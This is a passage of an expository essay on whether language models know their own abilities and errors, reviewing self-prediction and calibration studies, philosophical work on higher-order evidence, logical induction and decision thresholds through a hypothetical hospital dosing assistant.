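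A model may predict its own results less well than a poll of other models does. The researchers asked some models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a confidence score. Claude 3 Haiku's score predicted its own results on SQuAD with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average reply across all the models predicted them with an AUROC of 0.75. The average won six of seven such comparisons and nearly tied the other. Some advantage is unsurprising because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual models, but a model with useful private knowledge should have been harder to beat.

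Another comparison used a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of what the model wrote before it replied, including hedges ("maybe") and corrections ("wait"). On legal questions it reached an AUROC of 0.79, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's own replies scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Moran and Whiting infer that models write down signs of their own uncertainty and then fail to use them. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven, because they trained the classifier on graded answers from the same model, and the model had never seen those grades. The classifier already reached 0.66 using features of the question alone.

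### Solving the problem to find out

On MATH, $\tau$ averaged 0.072, exceeded 0.3 for several pairs, and persisted between models of similar accuracy. When the researchers read the models' responses, they found that models trained to reason at length had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. What looked like each model's knowledge of its own abilities may therefore have come from these attempts.

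The pattern across pairs fits this explanation. The median $\tau$ was 0.129 when only one model in a pair had such training, and there was no significant effect when both or neither had it.

A hospital might be willing to rely on trial runs, but it should be concerned that the effect is missing between two reasoning models. If both models try the problem first, their attempts should show which of them can solve it, but apparently they don't. A model that reaches a wrong answer may usually treat it as correct, or two strong models may disagree on too few problems to reveal a pattern.

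### What single yes-or-no replies could hide

Moran and Whiting asked each model for one yes-or-no reply to each question, with random variation switched off. If one model is 95% sure of an answer and another is 55% sure, both say yes and the test records no difference. Some of a model's knowledge of its own particular abilities could lie in such differences. They chose binary replies because models from different companies use graded scales differently, and Dai and Wang's finding that replies cluster on round numbers suggests that graded replies might not have helped much.

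SQuAD may also exaggerate how much the models share. Some of its questions make little sense without their passage. No model can answer a question like "How many of them attended?" (a hypothetical example), and every model can recognize this, so agreement on such questions is weak evidence that models know their own gaps. The researchers acknowledge that removing the passages probably made the dataset more ambiguous.

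The six benchmarks also don't test whether a model knows the date its knowledge ends, which clearly should differ between models. Qian and colleagues found that the facts GPT-5 claimed to know stopped at about its own training cutoff, a date that would be wrong for a model trained later. Finally, the study covers only what models state when asked. The games in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* instead test whether a model hands over the questions it would get wrong.

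### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other studies have found that models do know something about themselves that other models don't. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about how it would reply to a prompt, such as what the second character of its next word would be if it continued a sentence, or whether it would pick the more profitable of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

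If Llama 3.1 70B had only the training examples to draw on when predicting its own behaviour, GPT-4o, a more capable model, should have predicted Llama about equally well from the same examples. On new datasets, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 training examples.

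In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained no questions about hypothetical replies. The altered model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not simply repeating what it had learned about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. To predict the second character of the reply it would give, a network would compute the reply in its earlier layers and extract the character in later ones. With longer outputs, models could not predict how long a reply would be, whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would name the main character of a story. Self-simulation would explain these failures, because a network cannot compute a whole story before it produces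 the first token.

Models also had no advantage in predicting one of their systematic weaknesses, which is that they sometimes abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Of all the behaviours in the study, this is the one a self-model would most need to cover. Llama predicted whether it would abandon its answer with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, given the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

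*Looking Inward* describes models from 2024. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the benchmark Introspect-Bench, without training them for the task. The benchmark has four parts, and in each the model must reply without written reasoning.

- The model predicts a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply it would give to a prompt.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length.
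- Shown one of its replies, it picks out the question that produced it from five versions with similar wording.
- It writes indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word.

Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This was true even of Qwen3-235B, the worst at predicting itself.

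But some of the tasks are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Two copies of a model have the same word associations, so they could do well at the clue game even if neither represented anything about itself. Nearly every model also scored above 90% on the game, which leaves little room for differences between models.

The results of the dilemma task have another possible explanation. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its considered choices than its quick answers were, which the researchers take as proof that models have access to their longer-term behaviour. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its considered choices by analysing the dilemmas more carefully, without any knowledge of its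 own habits.

### Near-copies as a control

A more general objection applies to every comparison between different models. A model that ignored the word "you" in the question and just worked out a sensible reply would still predict itself best, because the same weights produce both the prediction and the behaviour. To show that a model has special knowledge of itself, researchers need to compare it with a model that behaves almost identically.

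Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some of these were versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The researchers measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence $S_1$ and an ungrammatical one $S_2$ in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the sentences:

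$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

The other measure, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, is the strength of the model's preference when it is prompted to say which sentence is better English. If model A can access its own probabilities, its replies to the prompt should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow model B's, even if B is nearly the same as A.

The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never rose above 0.25, and the probabilities of a near-copy predicted the replies about as well as the model's own did. After the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words in ordinary text and in nonsense, gave the same result.

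The models judged grammar well above chance by both measures, so they had understood the questions. They seem to have two partly separate bodies of knowledge about language, one for producing sentences and one for talking about them. The adding model that described the school method of carrying the 1 may be a similar case.

### How far these results conflict

| Study | What the model predicts | Training for the task | Compared with | Advantage for itself |
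|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran and Whiting | Whether its answer will be right | None | 19 other models | None at similar accuracy, apart from trial runs |
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of its short reply | 30,000 examples | Different models with the same training | 13–17 points for Llama and GPT-4o |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its words and choices, or the source of a reply | None | Different models | Yes, on average |
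| Song and colleagues | Its preferences between sentences or words | None | Models including near-copies | None beyond similarity |

The first two results are compatible. A network can predict its reply by running part of the computation that produces it, but whether the reply is right depends on the world. Binder and colleagues also make this point. The dosing assistant could correctly predict that it will answer "10 mg" without any information that the authorities changed the dose to 5 mg.

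Training may also matter. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models, after training, predict their own correctness better than other models do, and found mixed but generally positive results with models of about GPT-3's level. None of the 20 models in the later study was specially trained for its test. A model trained on grades of its own answers may well pass the swapping test where an untrained one fails, because those grades are specific to it.

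The results on behaviour are harder to reconcile with those on language. A model needs no outside facts to report which of two sentences it prefers, because the network itself computes that preference. Song and colleagues point out that the earlier study trained its models to predict themselves and did not control for how similar the models were. Introspect-Bench does without that training but does not control for similarity either, so the self-prediction advantage it reports could still come from shared weights rather than self-knowledge.

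The evidence from the altered GPT-4o partly answers the objection about similarity, because the model's predictions followed its new behaviour even though the model was nearly the same before and after the change. But a model that just worked out a sensible reply would also have changed its predictions when its weights changed. A better test would train near-copies to predict one another, then check whether each still predicted its own behaviour better than the others did.

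For now, the evidence better supports the view that models can sometimes work out what they would do a short way ahead and report it. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) is similarly cautious about the concept-injection experiments, calling a year of results "fairly messy" and judging that much of the apparent introspection can be explained in other ways.

A general sense of what models find hard is still useful where models share the same weaknesses. Any model may give an old dose after the authorities revise it, so all models would benefit from a tendency to doubt recently revised doses. A hospital needs assistants that can assess their own particular abilities when it has to choose between them, or when their gaps differ.

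### Predicting success before trying

A model could know roughly how good it is overall without knowing which questions it is unusually good at. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that all the models it tested on tasks with many steps were overconfident.

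Most of the models did better than chance at telling tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Barkan and colleagues did not check whether one model's predictions would have worked as well for another, so this result may reflect the same shared sense of difficulty. More capable models were generally no better at judging their own abilities. Only the Claude family clearly improved as its models became more capable.

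A second experiment examined whether models learn from failure. The researchers offered each model nine programming tasks, one at a time. The model earned one dollar for each task it solved and lost one dollar for each it tried and failed. It could decline any task, and it saw the results of all its earlier attempts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every task would therefore earn nothing on average, as would one that declined every task. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

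Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective and by the fifth offer was accepting about half, which raised its profits. But its ability to tell the tasks apart had not improved. It had some of that ability from the start, but made little use of it while it was accepting nearly everything.

Sonnet's overall estimate of its success moved closer to its true average, like Reporter A's figure in the dosing example, but it did not develop separate estimates for different kinds of question, like Reporter B's. Even the models that improved still expected to succeed more than half the time after failing half the tasks they could see. Their decisions were roughly rational given those expectations, so the problem was mainly their self-assessment.

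Models did not reliably become less overconfident as they worked through a task. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on the repairs they would complete and slowly on those they would fail, so it distinguished the two better at first, but later did so less well than at the start. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, was the only one to become much less overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen found a similar rise in confidence in debates, although here the models had no side to defend.

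The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two experiments switched off these models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't solve the tasks in advance. The third experiment let some models reason, but they judged their own abilities no more accurately than the others did.

### Models that do not know which model they are

Quick experiments on much newer models point the other way. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They correctly identified their model family, but not their version or whether they were a small or large model within that family.

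They also underestimated their abilities. Variengien asked them to place themselves on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's small tier, though Hong reports that Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index.

When the models had web access and could run code to test their own abilities, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training text ended and inferring that they were released after that date. This inference is sound, but it relies on dates rather than on their performance on the tests.

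Variengien suggests that models learn about themselves mostly from text about earlier models. Text written before a model's release cannot describe how that model performs, but it contains a lot about its predecessors. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach the model how well it performs, because the usual right-or-wrong reward doesn't train it to represent how often it succeeded, so it can acquire a skill without knowing that it has it.

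Models sometimes misidentify themselves, which supports the idea that their self-descriptions come from outside the model. The post *some models don't identify with their official name* reports that DeepSeek V3 claimed to be ChatGPT, and that Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude when a user said "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT in reply to one prompt in Chinese. Such errors could come from web pages full of ChatGPT transcripts or from a developer training one model on another's replies. In either case, the name would come from training data rather than from anything the model had detected about itself.

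The low scores are weaker evidence than the lack of change after self-testing. A model needs to know the scale as well as its own abilities to place itself on the index, and the newest models' scores came out after its training text ended. Developers may also train models to describe themselves modestly. After self-testing, however, the models could have looked up recent scores and compared them with their own results.

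Old text does not obviously explain why the models Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, since a model that mistakes itself for an older one should predict more failures. Both findings could still be true of one model if it draws on descriptions of past models when asked how capable it is, but judges by how familiar the task looks when asked whether it can write a particular program. It would then underestimate its general ability and overestimate its chances on particular tasks. Nobody has yet asked the same current models both questions, so the difference may simply reflect a year of progress.

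The models in Variengien's experiment learned little from testing themselves, so an assistant might not revise its estimate of its own abilities even when a harness supplies the model's correct name, version and test results.

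## How knowledge of one's own errors should change one's beliefs

An assistant that took its test results seriously would still need a way to turn them into beliefs about particular doses. A poor record on revised drugs seems to be a reason to doubt the dose the assistant has just recalled, even though the record is not evidence about how any drug works in the body. Philosophers disagree about whether this step is legitimate, and they have studied it mainly for human thinkers.

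### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of reason to become less confident that tomorrow will be sunny. One is an updated forecast, which is evidence about the weather. The other is learning that one's own forecasts have been systematically too optimistic, which is higher-order evidence and bears on the weather only because it indicates a fault in one's thinking. Christensen's later *Formulating Independence* describes higher-order evidence as evidence about the reliability or expected accuracy of one's thinking on a topic.

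In one of Christensen's examples, a medical resident prescribes a treatment, and a nurse then points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The resident should be less confident in the prescription until they have rechecked their thinking, even though their lack of sleep has nothing to do with which treatment suits the patient.

Higher-order evidence can give one thinker a reason to doubt a conclusion without giving others the same reason. The tired resident has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, but a rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same chart does not. Similarly, news that an engineer has compressed the dosing assistant's weights is a reason to doubt the assistant's calculations, but not a pharmacist's. By contrast, a red lamp shining on a wall gives everyone who sees the wall a reason to doubt that it is red.

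Knowing about one's own errors can also require setting aside good reasons, which Christensen calls bracketing. Suppose someone solves an easy logic puzzle, then learns that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people fail such puzzles while feeling normal. The drug may not have affected them, and the puzzle's premises still guarantee their answer. But they cannot reasonably use their answer as evidence that they were unaffected, since people who had failed the puzzle would argue the same way. If the answer were a medication dose for a critically ill patient, Christensen thinks it would be wrong to prescribe it without a second opinion.

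### A rule for recalibrating

How far should confidence move? Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), derives a precise answer. In Roush's example, a witness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns that confident eyewitnesses are usually overconfident. Let $P(q)$ be the thinker's confidence in a claim $q$, and let $\mathrm{PR}$ be an objective probability, which a track record can be used to estimate. The thinker's reliability at confidence $x$ is

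$$\mathrm{PR}(q\mid P(q)=x)=y.$$

The rule for updating is then

$$P_{\text{new}}(q)=P_{\text{old}}\bigl(q\mid P_{\text{old}}(q)=x \text{ and } \mathrm{PR}(q\mid P_{\text{old}}(q)=x)=y\bigr)=y.$$

In words, if one's confidence is $x$, and one's record shows that such beliefs are true with frequency $y$, one should move to $y$.

The derivation has two steps. First, if the thinker's confidence is $x$, and the objective probability of the claim given that confidence is $y$, then the objective probability of the claim is $y$. Second, under the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, confidence should match what one takes the objective probability to be, so the thinker's confidence should be $y$. Anyone who rejects the rule would have to keep a confidence of $x$ no matter what they learned about their own reliability, which Roush finds much less plausible than Lewis's principle.

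The rule can raise confidence as well as lower it, since some thinkers are underconfident. It uses the thinker's belief about their own reliability, so its results depend on the quality of the record that belief is based on.

One objection to this starting point comes from Andy Egan and Adam Elga, who argued that a coherent thinker who knows their own beliefs reasonably well cannot hold a belief confidently while regarding themselves as badly unreliable about it. Roush replies that the axioms of probability do not force confidence to equal objective probability, so someone can be 90% confident and also think the objective probability is 50%. This violates the Principal Principle, but it is coherent as long as the thinker is not absolutely certain what their own confidence is, and the rule corrects the violation. An AI system can avoid the conflict more simply by keeping the two numbers in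 separate places. The network produces 90%, and the harness treats this as an instrument reading and reports 50% to the ward. Roush similarly compares beliefs to thermometer readings and recommends treating one's own beliefs the same way as other people's.

Another worry is that the rule requires endless adjustments. Suppose the assistant has lowered its confidence in an answer from 90% to 50%, and that answers it was 50% sure of from the start are right 30% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 30% on that basis would be a mistake, because this answer started at 90%. According to Roush, a second adjustment would need a record of answers that began at 90% and that the rule had already lowered to 50%. Each further adjustment needs a narrower record, and a thinker should stop when the evidence runs out, which Roush suspects often happens after one step.

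### What the pattern of errors adds

Suppose the dosing assistant is 90% confident of a dose for a drug whose guidance has changed since the assistant was trained. The harness has stored 100 of the assistant's graded answers of this kind, all given with the same confidence. Fifty were right, 40 gave an outdated dose, and 10 were wrong in other ways, such as giving an adult dose for a child. Under Roush's rule, the assistant should lower its confidence to 50%.

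The rule does not determine where the other 50% should go. In 40 of the 100 cases, the right answer was a newer dose, which the assistant may never have seen. It should therefore put about 40% on "whatever the current guideline gives instead", even though it cannot yet name that dose. The assistant originally spread its remaining 10% over other doses it remembered for the drug. The simplest adjustment, multiplying each of those probabilities by five, would be wrong because it would put the whole 50% on remembered doses.

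This also shows what to check first. The harness can look up whether the revision changed this particular dose. If it did, the remembered dose is wrong and the guideline supplies the new one. If it did not, the 40 superseded answers are no longer relevant, and confidence rises to

$$\frac{50}{50+10}\approx 83\%,$$

assuming that the ten other failures all concerned doses that had not changed.

A different record could lead to the same 50% confidence but call for a different check. If 5 of 100 answers had been superseded and 45 had given an adult dose for a child, confirming that an answer hadn't been superseded would raise confidence only to 53%, so the assistant should check the patient's age first.

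### Whether the original evidence still counts

The assistant's memory of an old dose was never good evidence of the current one, so lowering its confidence loses little. The rule is harder to accept when the reasoning was sound. Suppose a guideline in the prompt gives 5 mg per kilogram, the child weighs 20 kg, and the assistant correctly works out 100 mg. The harness then reports that the assistant has been right on only 60% of such calculations since an engineer compressed the model's weights. Under the rule, the assistant's confidence should fall to 60%, even though the guideline and the child's weight still entail 100 mg.

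The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a case in which matching one's confidence to one's known reliability seems unfair. Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, but only Anton evaluates it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each adopts 60% confidence in their own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for having reasoned well.

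Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, gives an argument for this unease. Suppose that rational beliefs come from following correct rules, and that one such rule is to believe what one's evidence entails. That rule still applies after the bad news, because evidence that entails a conclusion still entails it when more evidence is added. If the assistant must also suspend judgement because of the news, then it ought both to believe that the dose is 100 mg and not to believe it.

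The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains why Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the usual ways of avoiding conflicts between rules for belief fail. If the rule included an exception for self-doubt, a thinker could get evidence that the amended rule is wrong and would need a further exception. If the rules were ranked, a thinker could have reason to doubt the ranking. A single "Über-rule" that gave the right response to every possible situation would never conflict with another rule, but nobody could grasp it. It would also have to be immune to doubt, and if any rule can be immune, the original one might as well be. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even if the thinker has what looks like strong evidence that it is not. On this view, the assistant may stay confident in 100 mg.

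The conclusion would put the assistant in the awkward position of reporting both that the dose is 100 mg and that it has probably miscalculated. Sophie Horowitz argues that anyone who may reason this way may also talk themselves out of the doubt. An assistant could do 50 calculations, mark each one right because it agrees with its own result, and conclude from this perfect record that the compression had done no harm. This is also a practical danger for any system that grades its own record.

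Other philosophers have tried to let evidence that one's reasoning may be faulty affect one's beliefs without the contradiction. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, accepts the exceptions, so that you should draw the conclusion unless, according to a correct rule, this form of inference is invalid or you are likely to misapply it. Skipper grants that more exotic doubts need further layers of exceptions, but these two are enough for ordinary cases. Bradley (2019) holds that every rule of this kind can be overridden, and accepts that the result is an unwieldy and possibly infinite Über-rule. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, denies that a cautious thinker is ignoring good reasons, because self-doubt can leave someone unable to rely competently on those reasons, even if they are sound.

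Under Roush's own rule, the original evidence matters because it produced the confidence $x$, which determines which part of the record applies. If an assistant is right 60% of the time when it is 99% confident and 45% of the time when it is 70% confident, stronger evidence still leads to higher final confidence. The rule does not help Anton if he and Ana started out equally sure.

For someone who designs an AI system, Miriam Schoenfield gives the most useful reply. She distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. A person who always runs late may do best to plan to leave at 10:00, even though leaving at 10:30 would be ideal. Similarly, "Be certain whenever the calculation is correct" would be an excellent plan if the assistant could follow it, but it can't tell which of its calculations are correct. If 60 out of 100 calculations are right, always reporting 60% confidence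 gives a Brier score of 0.24, which is better than the 0.39 from always reporting 99%. However, reporting 60% makes the assistant less accurate about each calculation it got right.

Christensen accepts this drawback. He thinks the best available response to higher-order evidence can still fall short of an ideal, such as believing what one's evidence entails. But because the doubt concerns one particular thinker, the original evidence can still be useful. A pharmacist can use the same guideline and weight to become fully confident in 100 mg, and a calculator can compute the dose from them.

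### Which past answers to count

The 50% figure came from "answers of this kind", a class that someone had to define. Any answer belongs to many classes, and its apparent reliability depends on which one is used, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem.

| Past answers given with 90% confidence | Right | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 340 of 400 | 85% |
| Drugs with revised guidance | 50 of 100 | 50% |
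| Revised antibiotics, for children | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Roush advises using the most specific class for which one has data and whose features one has reason to think are relevant. For a question about a revised antibiotic for a child, this seems to favour the last row, but four answers are hardly enough. By a standard calculation, one success in four is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 80%. Fifty successes in 100 narrow the range to about 40% to 60%.

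Statisticians often compromise by using the broader class to make up for missing data. If the harness treats the 50% rate as ten earlier answers, five of them right, and adds the four answers about children's antibiotics, one of them right, it gets 6 out of 14, or 43%. As more answers about children's antibiotics come in, they gradually outweigh the ten assumed ones. Choosing ten rather than two or fifty requires a judgement about how similar the drugs are, and the record alone is not enough to make that judgement.

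Sometimes a question belongs to two classes, neither more specific than the other. Suppose the assistant is right about 50% of revised drugs and 95% of injected ones, but has never answered a question about a revised injected drug. Its record alone doesn't determine how likely it is to be right about one. Knowing why it fails helps. If the failures come from outdated training text, whether the drug is injected makes no difference, and 50% is the better estimate. Knowing the cause also makes it possible to tell when a class is no longer relevant, which is why Reporter C dropped its 50% figure once the hospital supplied current guidelines.

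The record also depends on how often the situation that causes the error arises. The 40 superseded answers partly reflect how many revisions changed a dose during that period. If this year's revisions mostly reword safety warnings, the remembered dose will be right more often than the record suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order evidence, estimates of reliability must take such base rates into account.

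An assistant must also avoid using the judgement in question to define the class of cases it corrects. For example, if it exempted "well-known doses", it would also exempt superseded doses, because they look well known to it. Several philosophers make a similar demand, called Independence, that thinkers assess their own reliability without relying on the reasoning they have cause to doubt.

If it is unclear whether the record applies, the assistant can adjust its confidence part of the way. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability. In a simple version, an assistant that is 90% confident, but thinks there is an 80% chance that its record of 50% accuracy applies, lowers its confidence to $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.9=58\%$.

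### Errors that look like knowledge

All of this assumes that somebody has graded the past answers. A system cannot always grade them itself. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* explains, in discussing why trained confidence tends to follow output consistency, that training text contains mistakes and that a model may be as sure of a mistake it has absorbed as it is of a fact. If its internal signal is the same in both cases, the model cannot use that signal to tell them apart.

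A model can still detect some of its confident errors. When Gemma reviewed its quiz answers, it rejected about a third of the wrong ones. A review could reveal an error if the network also stores information that conflicts with its first answer. If everything it has stored agrees with the old dose, only outside information can reveal the error.

The hospital might look to a second assistant for that information. Suppose it is also right 80% of the time but gives a different dose. Roush points out that the rule cannot then be applied to both, because two incompatible claims cannot both have an 80% chance of being true. The hospital also needs to know how often each assistant is right when they disagree. If each has been right in 40% of past disagreements, and neither in the remaining 20%, the hospital should be 40% confident in each dose. Agreement can be even less informative. If both assistants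 learned from text of the same period, they may give the same outdated dose, so their agreement would not be evidence that the dose is current.

### Whether a finite system can describe its own limits

Even if the hospital gave the assistant plenty of feedback, there might be a limit on how much the assistant could know about its own errors. Yax and colleagues argue informally that a system's knowledge takes up storage, and that a complete description of the system's limits could not fit in the space left over. They compare the problem to a map that has to show the world and also contain a complete drawing of itself.

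The argument assumes that a description has to be as long as what it describes, which is often false. Programmers can write a short program that prints its own source code, so being finite does not by itself prevent a system from describing itself. A general rule can also apply to itself without being made longer. For example, "Anything I learned may have changed since my training ended" covers every stored dose as well as whatever the system learned in training about its own weaknesses.

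A list of errors can be compressed only to the extent that the errors share a condition. In the comparison of the three reporters, the assistant got 300 of 1,000 dosing questions wrong. Specifying which 300 takes about 880 bits with no other information. If the system also knows which 500 drugs have revised guidance, and that its error rate is 50% for those and 10% for the rest, it needs about 735 bits, so this one short rule removes about a sixth of the uncertainty. A rule about adult doses given for children would remove some more, but errors with nothing in common would have to be listed one by one.

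If a system had a complete list of its wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, it could correct them all and would have no errors left on those questions, because knowing that such an answer is wrong means knowing the right one. This suggests that storage is not the main obstacle to having such a list. The dosing assistant could have unlimited memory and still not know about a revision that nobody had told it about.

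Yax and colleagues say that perfect metacognition may be out of reach, and that it is better to ask how close a system can get. They speculate that a model could approach the limit by combining its general sense of how settled its answers are with knowledge of its past accuracy in familiar subjects.

### A reasoner that no efficient bettor can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a mathematical ideal of a reasoner that learns from all its recognisable errors. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Each probability is treated as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement 90%, it must be willing to buy or sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Every day the reasoner sets new prices, and a separate process supplies more proved theorems.

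The reasoner faces traders, which are programs that place bets based on the prices. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by constructing it. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, and each day finds prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing.

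If a logical inductor kept giving 90% to a recognisable class of statements that were true half the time, a trader could sell those tickets and make 40 cents on each, on average, for ever. Its prices must therefore stop doing this. Let $T_i$ be 1 if statement $\phi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, pick out a class of statements that never runs out. If an efficient procedure can compute the weights, and the truth of each selected statement can be worked out before the next one comes up, then

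$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\bigl(P_i(\phi_i)-T_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}\longrightarrow 0.$$

The average error in the class converges to zero. This guarantee resembles multicalibration, but it covers every group that an efficient procedure can pick out, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. Here too, convergence requires timely outside feedback. Without it, the average error is still guaranteed to return close to zero repeatedly, but it may drift away in between.

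Over time, a logical inductor also becomes nearly certain of what its own current probabilities are, to within a small margin. It also comes to trust its later beliefs. For example, conditional on giving a statement more than 70% on some later day, it now gives that statement about 70% or more. This trust is justified because a trader could profit from any lasting and recognisable bias in the later probabilities.

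These theorems describe what happens in the long run and set no limit on how long it takes. At any given time, a logical inductor may still be making many errors, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The algorithm avoids the finite-storage argument only because its computation keeps growing. Its feedback consists of proved theorems, which do not go out of date as an answer key for drug doses can.

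Trained networks fall far short of this ideal, and sometimes even a very simple bettor could beat them. In the debates that Prasad and Nguyen staged between different models, the average final bet was 83%, although only one side could win. Someone who sold each side a ticket at those prices, paying one dollar if that side won, would have collected about $1.67 per debate and paid out one dollar. Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports indicated knowledge of facts from seven quarters in which its accuracy was no better than chance, so a bettor could have won by looking only at the date in the question.

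Ordinary training does not search for bettors who could profit from a model's errors. It reduces average error on a finite set of examples and then usually stops, so a pattern of mistakes that appears later can persist for as long as the model is in use. A trained model also has less reason than a logical inductor to trust its later beliefs. The inductor's later beliefs draw on new theorems and more computation, while a model that reasons for longer about a date it never learned has only its own earlier text to draw on.

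## Acting on self-assessment

A more accurate belief about a dose helps a patient only if it changes what the assistant does. The assistant could answer, decline, ask the nurse for missing details, look the dose up, try again or pass the question to a pharmacist. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do and what each alternative would achieve.

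### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer gains $b$ points, a wrong one loses $c$, and declining scores 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$V(p)=pb-(1-p)c,$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

With $b=1$ and $c=3$, the threshold is 0.75. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse in their grading proposal, choosing the threshold first and working out the penalty from it.

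On the original mix of dosing questions, Reporter A assigns 70% confidence to every answer, which is below the threshold, so it declines every question and earns nothing. This is the right decision given what it knows, because answering every question would lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Reporter B answers the questions about stable drugs, earning an average of 0.6 points on each, and declines the rest. Its average across all questions is 0.30 points.

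Reporter C also knows that a current guideline would correct the errors on revised drugs. If a lookup lowers the score by 0.10 and raises accuracy there to 90%, each of those questions earns 0.5, and C's average is 0.55. The table adds the option of asking a pharmacist, who in this example is right 98% of the time and whose attention lowers the score by 0.50.

| Action | Stable drug | Revised drug |
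|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Look up the guideline, then answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hand over to the pharmacist | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Deciding on a lookup takes a second probability, $q$, the chance of being right afterwards. If the lookup costs $k$ and the assistant would otherwise answer from memory, the lookup pays when

$$q-p>\frac{k}{b+c}.$$

Here that is an improvement of only 2.5 percentage points. If the assistant would otherwise decline, the lookup is worthwhile when $q$ is above $(c+k)/(b+c)$, or 77.5%. Reporter B has no good estimate of $q$. It still gives 50% for a revised drug after the guideline arrives, so it would do the lookup and still decline.

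Suppose a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. The threshold is then 0.5, and Reporters A and B both score 0.40, because B gains nothing by declining the revised drugs. Reporter C scores 0.75. Discrimination and calibration have value only when they improve a decision. At a threshold of 0.75, an assistant that reports 95% when the truth is 80% is still right to answer, but one that reports 80% when the truth is 70% answers when it should decline.

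The hospital could also look up every dose, which requires no self-knowledge. With the original penalty, that would earn 0.50, only slightly less than C's 0.55. If each lookup deducts 0.30, the gap widens, with 0.30 for looking up every dose and 0.45 for C. So a self-model is most useful where checking is expensive, slow or sometimes impossible.

### Games that need no confidence report

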